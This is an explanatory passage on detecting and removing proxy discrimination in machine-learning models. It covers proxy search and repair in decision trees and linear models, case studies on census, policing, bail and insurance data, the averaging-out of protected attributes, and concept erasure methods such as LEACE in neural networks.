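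But the strength of the guarantee depends on the thresholds. Suppose the judge rejects T in the masked retailer's program, with ε and δ still at 0.6 and 0.3. Replacing both copies of T would change the advertisement for half of all customers. Replacing only the copy for customers who ignore advertisements would change it for a quarter, and the remaining copy would have an influence of 0.25, below δ. The program would then pass, even though everyone who reads advertisements would still get the same one. A δ of 0.1 would prevent this failure, but a proxy that affected fewer people could remain in the program in the same way.

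### Census and school records

Datta and colleagues tested the whole procedure on the Adult data. In their scenario, a financial company wants to find high-income customers without relying on marital status. They left marital status out of the training data, kept it for testing, and trained a decision tree to predict income. The search found a strong proxy based on each person's relationship to the householder, which was essentially a more detailed version of marital status.

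Deleting that input and retraining the tree did not eliminate proxy use. With thresholds of 0.1 for both association and influence, the search found a new proxy, which picked out people of one sex who were aged 31 or under and had a capital loss of at most $1,882.50. None of these conditions is about marriage, though being 31 or under would plausibly help to predict it. A check of the new tree's output would have missed this proxy because the tree's predictions had a low association with marital status.

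Deleting age, sex and capital loss as well could have made the model much less accurate. Datta and colleagues instead ran the repair algorithm, which removed every part that exceeded the thresholds and left most of the tree unchanged. They do not report how many predictions changed. Still, the experiment clearly shows that retraining can replace one proxy with another, and that a search can find the replacement.

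In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues used the same dataset to simulate a bank that must not base loans on gender. The bank's model was a decision tree whose top split tested relationship status, which includes the values "husband" and "wife". The repair left that split in place and replaced a test of education further down one branch with a constant. This greatly reduced the top split's influence and lowered the association between the tree's decisions and gender. The repaired tree meets the thresholds, but a bank might struggle to explain to a regulator why its model still begins by testing a proxy for gender. The researchers say the ideal solution would have been to remove the indications of gender from the relationship variable.

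They also looked at a Japanese dataset of 125 applications for consumer credit. It comes with an expert's rules for deciding applications, one of which rejects unemployed, unmarried women. A comment in the original file calls this rule "quite discriminatory". Datta and colleagues deleted gender and trained a tree, whose decisions then had an association with gender of only 0.005. The test for joblessness at the top of the tree had an association of 0.020, which they thought a lender might be able to justify. Both numbers are hard to interpret because, in a sample this small, two unrelated yes-or-no variables would have an average association of about 0.003 by chance.

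Datta and colleagues tested their software by planting a known proxy in a model. They trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then inserted the alcohol tree at random positions in the grade tree. The search found the proxy every time. The completeness theorem already guarantees this result, so the experiment tested the software more than the method.

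They then used the planted trees to measure how often the repaired model agreed with the unrepaired one, with both thresholds at 0.01. Agreement fell linearly as the planted proxy's influence rose. This result more or less follows from the definitions. Suppose a fifth of students reach the planted tree, which gives its two answers equally often. Its influence is 0.1, and replacing it with a constant changes the answer for 10% of students. If twice as many students reach it, both figures double.

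Agreement is also a limited measure of how much accuracy repair loses. The unrepaired model contained a tree that predicts drinking where it should have predicted grades, so a change in its output might have been an improvement. The experiment supports the claim that removing a minor proxy changes few decisions, but it does not show how much predictive accuracy an operator would lose by removing a proxy that the model had learned in training. In some cases, repair lost no accuracy because the training software had left unnecessary splits in the tree.

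### Linear models as a problem in geometry

Searching through every group of terms is hopeless for a linear model with 90 inputs. Yeom and colleagues solved this by allowing more parts, the weighted components described earlier. For the model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, where each α is between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many components, but they form a continuous region, so an algorithm can move through it towards the strongest proxy without listing every component.

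The measure of influence, Var(P) / Var(Ŷ), comes from the same swap. A regression model predicts a number, so almost any swap will change its output slightly, and counting changes would be useless. Yeom and colleagues instead take the average squared change, which equals twice the variance of P, and divide it by the same quantity for the whole model.

The search is easier to picture if each term is an arrow whose squared length is the term's variance. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is then the correlation between their terms. Association is the square of this correlation, so it is strong enough if the component's arrow points close enough to the direction of Z or the opposite direction. For ε = 0.5, the largest permitted angle is 45 degrees. The permitted directions around Z form a cone, and the algorithm looks for the component with the longest arrow inside it. It runs once for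 this cone and once for the opposite cone. If the longest arrow it finds belongs to a component with an influence of at least δ, the model has proxy use.

The exact form of this problem gives no false alarms and misses no proxies, as long as the software finds the true maximum. That is difficult when maximising a length, because the software can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Yeom and colleagues therefore also give an approximate version, which adds up the lengths of the separate terms instead of measuring the length of their combined arrow. This turns the problem into a second-order cone program, which standard software can solve quickly and reliably.

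The separate lengths always add up to at least the combined length, just as a winding route is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. The approximate version can therefore overestimate influence but never underestimate it. If its estimate is below δ, the model has no proxy use at those thresholds, but an estimate above δ may be a false alarm.

False alarms are most likely when terms cancel. In the earlier example with x₁ = Z + N and x₂ = −2N, no component with an association of at least 0.5 has an influence above 1, but the cone program's estimate is 5.8 because it adds the lengths of two arrows that point in partly opposite directions.

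As explained earlier, a ban on proxy use is stricter than a requirement for equal average predictions, because it also covers proxies whose effects cancel out. Any gap between the averages appears as an association between the whole model and Z. If Z is a yes-or-no attribute, this association is

(gap between the groups' average predictions)² × Var(Z) / Var(Ŷ).

For the car insurer that deleted sex from its data, the average gap was 3, the variance of Z was 0.25 and the variance of the prices was 6.25, which gives 3² × 0.25 / 6.25 = 0.36.

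### Chicago's list of people at risk

The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. The formula had eight inputs, including age, previous arrests for violent offences and gang membership. Its creator said it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination, so Yeom and colleagues expected to find only weak proxies.

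Yeom and colleagues kept 290,085 of the 398,684 rows in the published data, those with complete records for people listed as Black or white and as male or female. They did not have the formula for the scores, so they trained a linear model to reproduce them, and it explained about 80% of the variation. The table shows the most influential proxy for race at each association threshold.

| Minimum association | Influence found by exact search | Cone program's estimate | Actual influence of the cone program's component |
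|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.882 | 1.693 | 0.848 |
| 0.02 | 0.226 | 0.668 | 0.187 |
| 0.03 | 0.109 | 0.382 | 0.099 |
| 0.04 | 0.043 (stopped early) | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 (stopped early) | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The cone program's estimates were mostly three to four times too high. With ε at 0.02 and δ at 0.3, it would have raised a false alarm, since its estimate was 0.668 but the highest influence found was 0.226. Checking the actual influence of the component it returns can avoid such false alarms but can also miss a violation. With δ at 0.2, that component would pass with an influence of 0.187, but the exact search found another that fails with 0.226. At a threshold of 0.05, the exact search stopped early because of a numerical problem and gave a slightly worse answer than the cone program. An auditor therefore has reason to run both searches, each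 of which took less than a second.

Yeom and colleagues found the results consistent with their expectation. The proxies for race had little influence once the association threshold ε passed about 0.03 or 0.04, and the proxies for gender were weaker still. They advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, because both measures are squares and an association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The list passes when ε and δ are both 0.05 but fails when ε alone is lowered to 0.03, so the verdict is sensitive to a fairly small change in ε.

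The conclusion also rests on a copy of the model that does not capture a fifth of the variation in the real scores, and the analysis cannot rule out a link between that fifth and race. The analysis covers only people on the list and does not examine how they got there.

### Exempting gang membership

Some inputs may be acceptable even though they predict race. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one variable, such as an input that directly causes the outcome. They mention the number of previous convictions as a possible example. The exemption works somewhat like a resolving variable in the causal account of Kilbertus and colleagues, but does not require a causal graph.

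A proxy is exempt if it stops being a proxy when the exempt variable's term is removed and its association with Z is not much higher than the exempt variable's own. The second condition is needed because even a perfect proxy can meet the first. Suppose X₁ is exempt and X₂ has no association with race, but X₁ + X₂ equals race exactly. Removing X₁ leaves only X₂, which is not a proxy, so X₁ + X₂ would be exempt under the first condition alone. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor decide how much higher the association may be. The search remains fast, because looking for proxies without the exempt variable only requires setting its α to zero.

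In the Chicago data, gang membership had the strongest association of any input with both race and gender. It is also a plausible cause of involvement in shootings, so it was the natural candidate for exemption. Before Yeom and colleagues exempted it, some components had associations with race above 0.06. Afterward, all remaining components were below 0.033. Gang membership therefore accounted for most of the stronger proxy use.

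This helps locate the source of the problem, but the exemption is a value judgement. If police are quicker to record Black people as gang members, the variable partly measures police behaviour, and exempting it also excuses that behaviour. A department that disagreed with the exemption could still see which variable was in dispute.

### Predicting crime rates with 90 inputs

For contrast, Yeom and colleagues deliberately built a naive model. They used the Communities and Crime dataset, which combines census and FBI data for 1,994 US communities, to predict each community's violent crime rate. They removed the variables that directly measure race and those with missing values, which left 90 inputs. The protected quantity was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents.

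As expected, the search found very strong proxies. One component combined 58 of the inputs and had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The best single input had an association of only 0.73. A reviewer who checked inputs one at a time would have noticed that input but missed the stronger proxy the model formed by combining it with others.

Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so its variance was 14.5 times that of the model's predictions. Other terms cancelled most of it out. Exempting any one variable made little difference, because closely related inputs could still form proxies that were almost as strong. Yeom and colleagues left exempting several variables at once for future work. After a brief look at the variables in these proxies, they doubted that anyone could justify them.

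They also report that the model "amplifies" bias, because its predictions had an association of 0.65 with racial composition, compared with 0.48 for actual crime rates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because predictions leave out the random variation in real crime rates, and removing noise strengthens a correlation. If the inputs explained about 74% of the variation in crime and the errors were unrelated to race, that alone would raise the association from 0.48 to 0.65.

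### Later approaches

Later researchers have mostly pursued parts of this work separately. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) introduces FairRepair, a tool that also edits a trained tree or forest. It uses a solver for logical constraints to make the model meet a fairness threshold while limiting how much its behaviour changes. Unlike the 2017 repair algorithm, which only makes a program smaller, FairRepair can add new paths to a tree. It does not aim to remove proxies. If the threshold compares outcomes between groups, the masked retailer would already meet it and the tool would have nothing to repair.

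In insurance, auditors can use the test described earlier to compare a pricing model's weights with and without the protected attribute. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), Colorado's insurance regulator recommends linear regression for premiums and logistic regression for application approvals, with race estimated from names and addresses where insurers have not recorded it.

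A shift in weights can reveal a difference that the linear search misses. In the car insurance example, adding sex cut the sports car's weight from 5 to 2, but Yeom and colleagues' measures are the same for both weights. The car is the model's only input in either case, so its influence is 1 and its association with sex is 0.36. But comparing weights would not reveal which combination of 58 inputs forms the strongest proxy.

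For a lender with thousands of variables, Sharma's test of single features is much simpler than searching the model, but it could miss a proxy like the one in the Adult data, which depended on age, sex and capital loss together. Weerts and colleagues similarly consider a single suspect input relatively easy to test, because an auditor can change it and see whether a person's score changes. They warn that a complex proxy is hard to separate from other characteristics associated with the protected group.

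Tschantz doubts that any strict test for proxy use is practical for models that combine many smaller ones, such as forests. Each smaller model is trained on different records or features and could pick up its own weak association, so an auditor may find slight use of every available input. He suggests starting with the largest uses. The δ threshold allows this, but it makes the known gap worse because a forest can spread a strong proxy across many weak parts.

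Neural networks are harder still because, according to Datta and colleagues, their language could express a deep network only as a program far too large to search, and auditors would need new ways to group its calculations into meaningful parts. *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning*, a dissertation from Carnegie Mellon, where the 2017 algorithms also originated, has the broader goal of explaining how machine-learning systems use information, so that the people who maintain them can repair violations of privacy and fairness.

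## Preventing proxy effects when a model is built

The search and repair algorithms work on a finished model and cannot yet handle large neural networks. A developer can avoid searching the model by acting before or during training. The usual method is to delete suspicious features. A developer can also train on the protected attribute and then average it out, or alter a suspicious feature so that it reveals less about group membership.

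### Deleting features

Many US lenders screen features before training and exclude those on their red lists. They may remove more after testing a model. Black and colleagues found that if a model produces unequal outcomes, most lenders look for a fairer one by "drop-one" analysis, in which they retrain the model without each feature in turn. A former regulator told the researchers that this "tends to be as far as companies go". One engineer called it an old method that no longer works.

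The car insurer's model uses the type of car, which affects claims, and a magazine subscription, which only reveals sex. The average price gap between men and women is 3.8. Dropping the subscription reduces the gap to 3.0, and dropping the type of car reduces it to 2.2. An analyst who looks only at the gap would therefore drop the type of car and keep the subscription, even though the subscription is a pure proxy.

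An analyst who refuses to lose any accuracy would drop neither feature, because both improve the predictions. The former regulator said several companies refused to lose any. A vendor recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another interviewee thought this inconsistent, because firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it for other reasons. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the original.

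Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders. Practice may also have changed since their study. Interviewees said they did this work mainly because regulators expected it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since finalised its rule removing disparate impact from its credit regulations.

Removing proxies is easiest to defend when it does not reduce a model's accuracy, and Fagan argues that lenders should always do it in that case. In his example, a bank replaces surname changes and joint accounts with military service, which has no link to marital status but predicts default equally well. He concedes that such a substitute is unlikely to exist. For cases where accuracy falls slightly, he suggests a legal cap on a model's total "proxy power".

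The strictest policy would delete the protected attribute and everything correlated with it. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) examined this option for algorithms that advise judges on whom to release before trial. In their data from New York City, every input they considered was correlated with race, so the policy would have left the algorithm with no inputs.

### Averaging out the protected attribute

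The alternative keeps the correlated features but stops them from gaining weight when the protected attribute is missing. It has three steps:

1. Train a model μ(x, z) on all the data, including the protected attribute.
2. For each new person, compute the prediction for every possible value of the attribute, leaving the person's other data unchanged.
3. Average these predictions with the same weights for everyone, usually each group's share of the population:

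h(x) = Σ P(z) μ(x, z).

For the car insurer, the fitted model is 10 + 5Z + 2X, and half of the customers are men. A sports-car driver's prediction is 17 as a man and 12 as a woman, so the price is their average, 14.5. For other cars the predictions are 15 and 10, so the price is 12.5. The difference of 2 is the effect of the car itself. The insurer does not need to know a customer's sex to set the price.

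A model trained without sex also averages the two predictions, but it uses different weights:

Σ P(z | x) μ(x, z).

Because 80% of sports-car drivers are men, this gives 17 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.2 = 16. The proxy effect comes from P(z | x), the guess at a driver's sex from their car. Averaging with P(z) instead leaves that guess out.

Nobody has to identify the proxies in advance. Once sex is in the training data, the magazine subscription gets a weight of zero because it adds nothing to the prediction. If interest in cribs depended only on pregnancy, the products behind Target's score would also get a weight of zero, and every shopper would get the same prediction.

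The table shows the loss in accuracy when the car is the only other input. The last column is the average squared difference between the price and a customer's true expected claims.

| Method | Sports car | Other car | Average gap, men minus women | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit sex | 16 | 11 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average out sex | 14.5 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 6.25 |
| Omit sex and delete the car | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 10.25 |

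Averaging is less accurate than omitting sex, but much more accurate than omitting the car as well. It also shifts costs from men to women, who pay 12.9 on average instead of 12.0, although their expected claims are only 10.4. Removing a proxy effect helps whichever group the proxies put at a disadvantage, which here is men.

Using population shares as weights can also leave the insurer short of money. Suppose that sports cars added a further 4 to men's claims only. The averaged prices would be 16.5 and 12.5. These would bring in 14.5 per customer, but claims would average 15.1. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that an insurer may choose other weights, for example to make prices correct on average. Here, counting men as about 59% of customers instead of 50% would close the shortfall.

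### From job seekers to bail and insurance

Pope and Sydnor (2011) introduced the idea in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* as a way to use contentious variables, such as zip codes and credit scores, without their proxy effects. They tested it on data for profiling workers and reported that it removed the proxy effects while preserving accuracy better than a ban on those variables.

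Yang and Dobbie applied the method to New York's bail system and called it "colorblinding inputs". They gave everyone the population average for race instead of averaging two predictions, which is equivalent in a linear model. Their model predicted who would fail to appear in court, using data on 264,379 Black and white men released before trial. Omitting race changed some weights. For example, a drunk-driving charge lowered predicted risk by 7.2 percentage points when the model omitted race and by 6.4 points when it included race.

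They then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. About 76% of the men in the data were Black. The table shows the percentage of released defendants who would be Black under each model.

| Share of defendants released | Race used | Race omitted | Race averaged out | Trained on white defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.6 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| 70% | 69.0 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
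| 90% | 73.8 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.5 |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that at a 50% release rate, averaging out race would free about 3,500 more Black defendants over five years than omitting it. Most of the improvement still came from omitting race. This was expected because the shift in weights depends on how much race itself predicts. Being Black added only 3.5 percentage points to predicted risk, and the whole model explained less than 5% of the variation in who failed to appear.

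The last column shows a second method they propose, which learns the weights from white defendants and applies them to everyone. It is meant to avoid learning from Black defendants' criminal records, which may partly reflect biased policing. This method does not always weaken a proxy by much. In an invented example with 100 people, a criminal record adds 70.7 percentage points to predicted risk if race is omitted, 54.1 if race is averaged out, and 66.6 if the model learns from white people only.

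In insurance, Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich introduced the averaged price in 2022, calling it "discrimination-free". *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. In their terms, a price set without using sex avoids direct discrimination, but it can still discriminate indirectly if other data serve as a proxy for sex.

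Researchers have since extended the method. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), one extension separates the causal routes by which an attribute affects the price, much as Kilbertus and colleagues do with resolving variables. That paper itself covers insurers that hold only a privacy-protected version of the attribute. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* handles several protected attributes using a barycentre, a kind of average.

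*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* acknowledges that the causal argument for discrimination-free pricing holds only if claims follow a certain causal pattern. In the example, sex is the only thing that affects both the choice of car and the claims. If long commutes also led people to buy sports cars and have more accidents, the weight of 2 would include part of the effect of commuting as well as the effect of the car. Averaging would still remove the weight that came from omitting sex, as Yang and Dobbie stress.

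### What averaging leaves in place

Group averages can still differ afterwards. In the insurance example, men pay 1.2 more than women because more of them drive sports cars. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example, omitting race gives average predicted risks of 67% for Black people and 32% for white people, while averaging it out gives 64% and 37%. They consider the remaining gap justified because it reflects differences in criminal records. They accept that these records, and the arrests that some models try to predict, may be biased, but they know of no systematic way to correct for this.

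Averaging also does not remove proxy use under every definition. Yeom and colleagues' measures do not change when the model's weight on the car falls from 5 to 2, so an auditor using them would report the same proxy use as before. Averaging comes closer to enforcing Prince and Schwarcz's definition, under which a variable is a proxy if it is useful because of its link with the protected trait. Prince and Schwarcz list requiring such models as a possible remedy.

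Averaging out a protected attribute is less reliable when a proxy for it is very strong. To average out sex for someone listed as "husband" in the Adult census data, the model has to predict the income of a female husband. The data contain only one, so this prediction would be little more than a guess. Some training methods, such as ridge regression, also undo part of the benefit, because they can let a proxy keep some of the attribute's effect even when the attribute is in the data.

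Errors in the protected attribute cause a similar problem. Suppose the insurer has only an estimate of each customer's sex, which is right 80% of the time regardless of the car. If it trains the model on the estimate and then averages over it, the sports car's weight falls from 5 to only 4.2, rather than to 2 as it would with accurate data. US lenders, who usually have to estimate race, would face the same problem.

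### Is it legal to train on the attribute?

To stop a model from using race indirectly, the developer has to give it data on race during training. Prince and Schwarcz, quoted by Yang and Dobbie, wrote that "in a very real sense, the process explicitly discriminates" to prevent discrimination.

Yang and Dobbie reply that a model's legality should depend on how it treats people. Their method gives the same prediction to two defendants who differ only in race. A model that uses race to predict does not, and a model that has learned proxies for race does so only in a formal sense. They argue that training on race is therefore not the kind of racial classification that courts examine most strictly. Courts have upheld other uses of race, such as census questions about race and descriptions of suspects that include it.

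Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, were less optimistic, expecting courts to treat race-aware techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action". That would put the techniques at serious risk under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts had increasingly barred universities from giving race a formal numerical weight in admissions, whatever the purpose. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based admissions strengthens that concern. However, unlike an admissions bonus, averaging gives nobody extra points for their race.

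These arguments concern the Constitution, which restricts public bodies such as courts. Private lenders worry instead about the ban on disparate treatment in credit law, and many take it to mean that they may not use protected data anywhere in model building. Black and colleagues think lenders overestimate this risk, but found that the worry shapes how lenders work. At many firms, only a separate compliance team sees data on race. One engineer said model builders were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the analysis that had found a problem. Another lender gives its builders an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it, to keep them from working out the demographic data through repeated runs.

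A lender organised in this way could not average out race without changing its rules. Some firms compromise by training many models without protected data and using that data only to choose among them. This is easier to defend, but it does not remove proxy effects from any of the models. In the EU, an insurer that wanted to train on ethnicity would also need an exception to the GDPR's rules on special categories of data.

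### Adjusting a feature

Sharma proposes a compromise between keeping a proxy and deleting it. A long credit history, for example, helps to predict repayment but also reveals that someone is older. A lender could cap the feature, so that everyone above a certain length gets the same value. Sharma's adjuster generalises this by learning a correction for each person from their other, non-proxy features:

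adjusted feature = x + g(other features).

The function g is itself a small model, either a neural network or a set of decision trees. Training looks for the g that minimises

D(adjusted feature, Z) + λ × (size of the correction).

D measures how much the feature reveals about group membership. For D, Sharma uses the statistic from the distributional proxy test, the group's largest share in any region of the feature. Because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, Sharma lets each record count partly towards neighbouring regions and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The second term keeps the corrections small, and a lower λ allows larger ones. The adjuster needs Z only during training. After training, the lending model receives the adjusted feature instead of the original.

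Sharma first tested this on artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to the group. At λ = 0.05, the adjuster cut the largest share by 46% to 72% for the three versions of the feature that the test had flagged, and all three then passed. Including three weaker versions that the test had not flagged, the range was 35% to 72%. When a flagged feature was strongly predictive, adjusting it kept 68% to 90% of the AUC that deleting it would have lost. When it was weakly predictive, the figure ranged from 39% to 137%, but deleting it would have lost so little AUC that these percentages mean little.

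The second test used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The feature to adjust was education, which Sharma had flagged as a proxy for "some other race" at a low cut-off. That group is 11.7% of the population, and the proxy test flags any share of at least 28%. The model's AUC was 0.896 with education unchanged, 0.887 with it removed, and about 0.895 with it adjusted by the neural network at λ = 0.05. The table lists the gains over removal.

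| Version of education | Group's largest share | Gain in AUC over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |

The adjuster clearly does better than noise, which lost most of the gain before it hid much about the group. But education had barely failed the test, and deleting it would have lowered AUC by only about 0.01. The experiment does not show how the method would perform on a strong proxy in real data.

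### Can the model undo the adjustment?

Suppose the adjuster adds three years to the credit history of everyone who rents their home. A renter with five years and an owner with eight both end up with eight, so the adjusted feature no longer tells them apart. But the lending model also knows who rents. It can subtract the three years and recover the original value:

x = adjusted feature − g(other features).

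Taken together, the model's inputs therefore contain exactly as much information about the group as before. Capping the credit history, by contrast, removes information that no later calculation can restore.

Whether a model would undo the adjustment in practice depends on how flexible the model is and how complicated g is. In the example, a decision tree could undo it by splitting on renting and then using a different cut-off in each branch. Sharma's prediction model in the artificial tests consisted of 100 small trees, which could probably reverse at least part of a simple correction. The accuracy it kept may therefore be due to the adjuster preserving the useful part of the feature or to the model partly rebuilding the original. A developer could check by training a separate model to predict group membership from all the inputs, once with the adjusted feature and once without it.

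Sharma measured how much the adjusted feature reveals by itself, but not how much it reveals in combination with other features. Sharma leaves that risk to disparate impact tests, which US credit regulators no longer require.

The adjuster may itself add a proxy. It can distinguish group members from other people with the same education only if the other features contain information about the group, and Sharma built two such columns into the artificial data because the method needs them. The correction g is then a calculation that is associated with the group and affects the result. If an auditor searched the adjuster and the lending model as a single program, g could appear on the list of witnesses, and a lender would have to explain why two applicants with the same education received different values of g.

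## Proxies inside neural networks and language models

The search for witnesses works on a decision tree because the tree consists of expressions that an algorithm can list and a person can read. A neural network has no such list of expressions, and instead passes data through successive layers of many units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The units' outputs for a given input are the network's activations.

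Datta and colleagues could in principle treat every unit as an intermediate computation, but a network can spread one concept over many units. Suppose Z is +1 for half of a population and −1 for the other half, and each of 100 units produces Z plus its own random noise with a standard deviation of 5. Each unit's squared correlation with Z is 1 / (1 + 25), or about 0.04, so a search of single units with a threshold of 0.05 would find nothing. But the average of all 100 units has a squared correlation with Z of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

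Testing every group of units is impossible, since a layer of 768 units has more than 10²³¹ groups. Yeom and colleagues avoided this by searching weighted sums, but their method works only if the whole model is one weighted sum. In a network, the auditor has to decide what counts as a part, which could be a unit, a whole layer or a weighted sum of units. Many researchers choose weighted sums, which they call directions because each set of weights defines a direction in a space with one axis per unit.

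### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used linear probes to look for a "user model" inside Llama-2-Chat, an open language model from Meta. After training on thousands of synthetic conversations, the probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy.

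Garg (2026) concludes in *How High Is 0.6?* that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users, because the conversations had been role-played to reveal the attribute. Garg trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters and words from the same conversations, without using the model, and it scored 92% to 98%. Probes for some other facts do much better than a classifier that uses only the text. When Garg trained the text classifier on true and false statements about numbers and tested it on statements about translations, it did no better than chance (49%), while published probes reached 97%.

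As with the chest X-ray models, a probe shows only association, even if it predicts the protected attribute better than the text alone does, because the rest of the network may not use the direction the probe finds. To show influence, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed "amnesic probing", which removes information about a property from a network's activations and checks whether the network behaves differently. The reasoning is that a network cannot use information that its activations no longer contain. Amnesic probing can also detect masked use. If the masked retailer's program were a network, removing the result of its test for vitamins or lotion would change many advertisements.

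However, removing information about Z can give misleading results. The output may stay the same even though the network uses the information, because another part of the network holds a second copy. The output may also change when the network never used Z, if the removal damages other information associated with Z. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers remove the information.

### Training against an adversary

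One approach is to train the network so that its activations never reveal Z. Developers add a second network, the adversary, and repeat three steps:

1. The main network turns each person's data into activations and uses them to predict the outcome.
2. The adversary tries to predict Z from the same activations, and training reduces its error.
3. Training then adjusts the main network to minimise (error on the outcome) − λ × (adversary's error).

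A higher λ puts more weight on hiding Z. Many implementations use a "gradient reversal" layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's training signal as it passes back into the main network, so the main network learns to make the adversary's predictions worse. Sharma lists adversarial debiasing among the methods lenders can use to find less discriminatory models.

Successful training shows only that this adversary failed to recover Z. A different classifier, trained afterwards on the finished activations, may still recover it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that such classifiers could partly recover protected attributes after several earlier methods, including ones that had retrained the language model itself. One test used short biographies labelled with 28 professions and aimed to hide gender while keeping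 profession. After the earlier methods, men and women in the same profession remained distinguishable.

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of dependence in stages instead of training an adversary. The measure is zero only if no smooth function of the activations correlates with any smooth function of the attribute. At each stage, the researchers record how much accuracy on the main task remains. Obliviator kept more accuracy than competing methods at every level of erasure, and it lost less accuracy with more capable language models.

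### Linear erasure

Linear erasure edits the activations of a trained network. An early method trains a linear probe for Z, removes the direction it finds, and repeats until new probes can no longer predict Z. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, R-LACE, as a game between a linear predictor and a linear edit chosen to make the predictor fail.

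*LEACE* (2023) replaced this repeated training with a formula. For a yes-or-no attribute, let μ be everyone's average activations, δ the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the edited activations are

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is a score for how far a person's activations lean towards one group. The formula shifts the activations along the line between the two averages until that score is zero.

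For example, suppose two activations are x₁ = Z + N and x₂ = N, where Z and N are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The formula subtracts x₁ − x₂, which equals Z, from x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, so both become N. Setting x₁ to zero would also hide Z, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1. *LEACE* proves that its formula makes the smallest such change of any linear edit that works.

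After the edit, both groups have the same average activations. The paper proves that the averages are equal exactly when no linear predictor of Z can achieve a lower average loss than one that gives everyone the same answer. This result covers every convex loss function, including those normally used to train linear probes. The guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in estimating the averages can leave linear traces of Z in new data.

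LEACE's guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose an activation is 0 for everyone in one group and equally often −1 or 1 in the other. Both groups average 0, so LEACE leaves the activation unchanged, and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about group membership from it. But the activation's absolute value reveals the group perfectly, and the next layer could compute that value with two units. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in practice for sex and race in chest X-rays. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes complete non-linear removal as largely an open problem.

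*LEACE* introduces "concept scrubbing", which applies the formula at each layer in turn to limit what later layers can rebuild. The paper uses it to measure how much language models rely on information about parts of speech.

### How erasure can create dependence on Z

He and colleagues studied a hospital that wants to share X-ray features so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing who has had a chest tube inserted. The two are closely linked because doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs. Of 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 1,423 showed a chest tube. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of those and in 11% of the others.

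Imagine a network with two activations, one for pneumothorax (1 or 0) and one for the chest tube, whose diagnosis depends only on the first. The network does not use the chest tube at all. LEACE has to give patients with and without tubes the same average on the first activation, so it subtracts about 0.77 from the activation of anyone with a tube and then shifts everyone up slightly:

| Patient | Pneumothorax activation before | After LEACE |
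|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 1 | 0.29 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 1 | 1.06 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | 0 | −0.71 |
| No pneumothorax, no tube | 0 | 0.06 |

The diagnosis now depends on the tube, and two patients with the same condition get different scores. He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the task is associated with Z. Activations that pass the linear test for Z must then either lose their linear information about the task or reveal something about Z among people with the same task label. Removing non-linear traces of Z as well does not avoid the problem.

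For use privacy, this means that erasure makes averages equal but does not necessarily prevent proxy use. It also means that a changed output is weak evidence of use in amnesic probing, since this network's output would change even though it had ignored the tube.

He and colleagues found that information about Z remained within task groups after LEACE for all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. On the X-rays, an overall test would have missed the remaining information, because an attacker who had only the features after erasure predicted chest tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

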